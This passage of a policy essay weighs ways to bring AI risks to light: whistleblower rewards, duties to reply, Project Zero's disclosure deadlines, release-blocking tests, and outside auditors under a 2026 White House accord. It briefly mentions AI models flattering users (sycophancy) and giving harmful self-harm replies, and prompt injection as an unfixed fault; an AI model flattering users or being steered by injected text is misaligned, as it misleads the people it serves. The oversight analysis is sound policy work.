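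Neither law has been in use for AI long enough to show results. Evidence from corporate fraud is mixed. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees they could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a reward encourages more employees to report fraud than a promise of protection does. A reward might also attract weak complaints, which would make serious ones harder to notice.

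### Duties to answer and deadlines

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations. That share includes companies and other recipients that, unlike the US Department of Transportation, had no duty to reply, so we can't conclude from it that the duty increases adoption. A better test would compare how often recipients with and without the duty adopt similar recommendations.

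The new whistleblower rules apply the same idea in a limited way. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to an employee who reports a danger. The EU directive requires an organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months. If a similar rule had applied to Miller's email, somebody at Uber would have had to decide what to say to him, but the crash came five days after the email, before a reply would have been due. An organisation can also meet a duty to answer by sending polite letters without changing anything.

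Security researchers put more pressure on companies by setting a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Of the 376 flaws it reported under this rule from 2019 to 2021, makers fixed 351, or 93 per cent. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly the same period. Companies may have become faster for other reasons, but Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) also found evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes. Once a flaw became public, the chance that the maker would release a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

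Deadlines make companies act faster but don't ensure that the fix is good. In the first half of 2022, Project Zero counted 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers were already using, and at least nine were variants of flaws that companies had patched before. Deadlines would also work less well for many faults in AI models. A maker can usually repair a programming error in 90 days, while prompt injection still has no complete fix after more than four years. Publishing the details of such a fault on a fixed date would mainly help attackers. A deadline could instead require the company to say whether it will restrict the feature, and why.

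### Tests that can block a release

A rule that keeps a product off the market until it passes a test removes the need for a brave employee. The best-known success of such a rule involved thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, wasn't satisfied with the safety data and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of children elsewhere were affected. Kelsey could act on a doubt, without having measured the danger, because the company had to satisfy her before it could sell the drug.

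We remember Kelsey because the drug she refused to approve turned out to be harmful. The same power to withhold approval also delays useful medicines, and the patients who would have benefited are much harder to count.

In AI, the slower release of Astra is the best evidence that such a rule can work. The 2025 promise on sycophancy is not publicly known to have slowed any release. One likely difference is that the cyber rule described the dangerous result in advance, whereas OpenAI has published no score at which flattery or harmful replies about self-harm would stop a launch. Without a fixed score, managers have to argue about every bad result when the product is nearly ready and delay is most painful.

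A company can change a threshold it sets for itself. Thresholds required by a regulator or a contract would be harder to change, but a bad test would then also be harder to correct.

### Outside auditors

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the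 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is easy to check against the accord and seems right. A company could ask for a narrow audit that left out the systems its staff worry about most. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor had separately signed new legislation on independent audits by mid-September.

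*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) shows how much these details can matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under this arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants then polluted less.

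AI companies will choose their own auditors, and the published commitments include no central fund or independent recheck. Judging whether a model is safe is also much harder than measuring smoke, though AI companies have to worry more about public attention than a textile mill in Gujarat does. METR admitted that worry about putting off other companies had affected some of its drafting, even though OpenAI didn't pay it, and an auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee has a stronger reason to be tactful.

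Auditors could have helped most with the sightings at OpenAI in late May 2026, if they had been allowed to read the logs and talk to the team that saw the message board. They would have been less useful to Robbie Miller, whose executives already had the information. For a case like his, the important part of the accord is the board committee, which is supposed to oversee the company's response to the auditors' findings. The signatories have not committed to publishing those findings.
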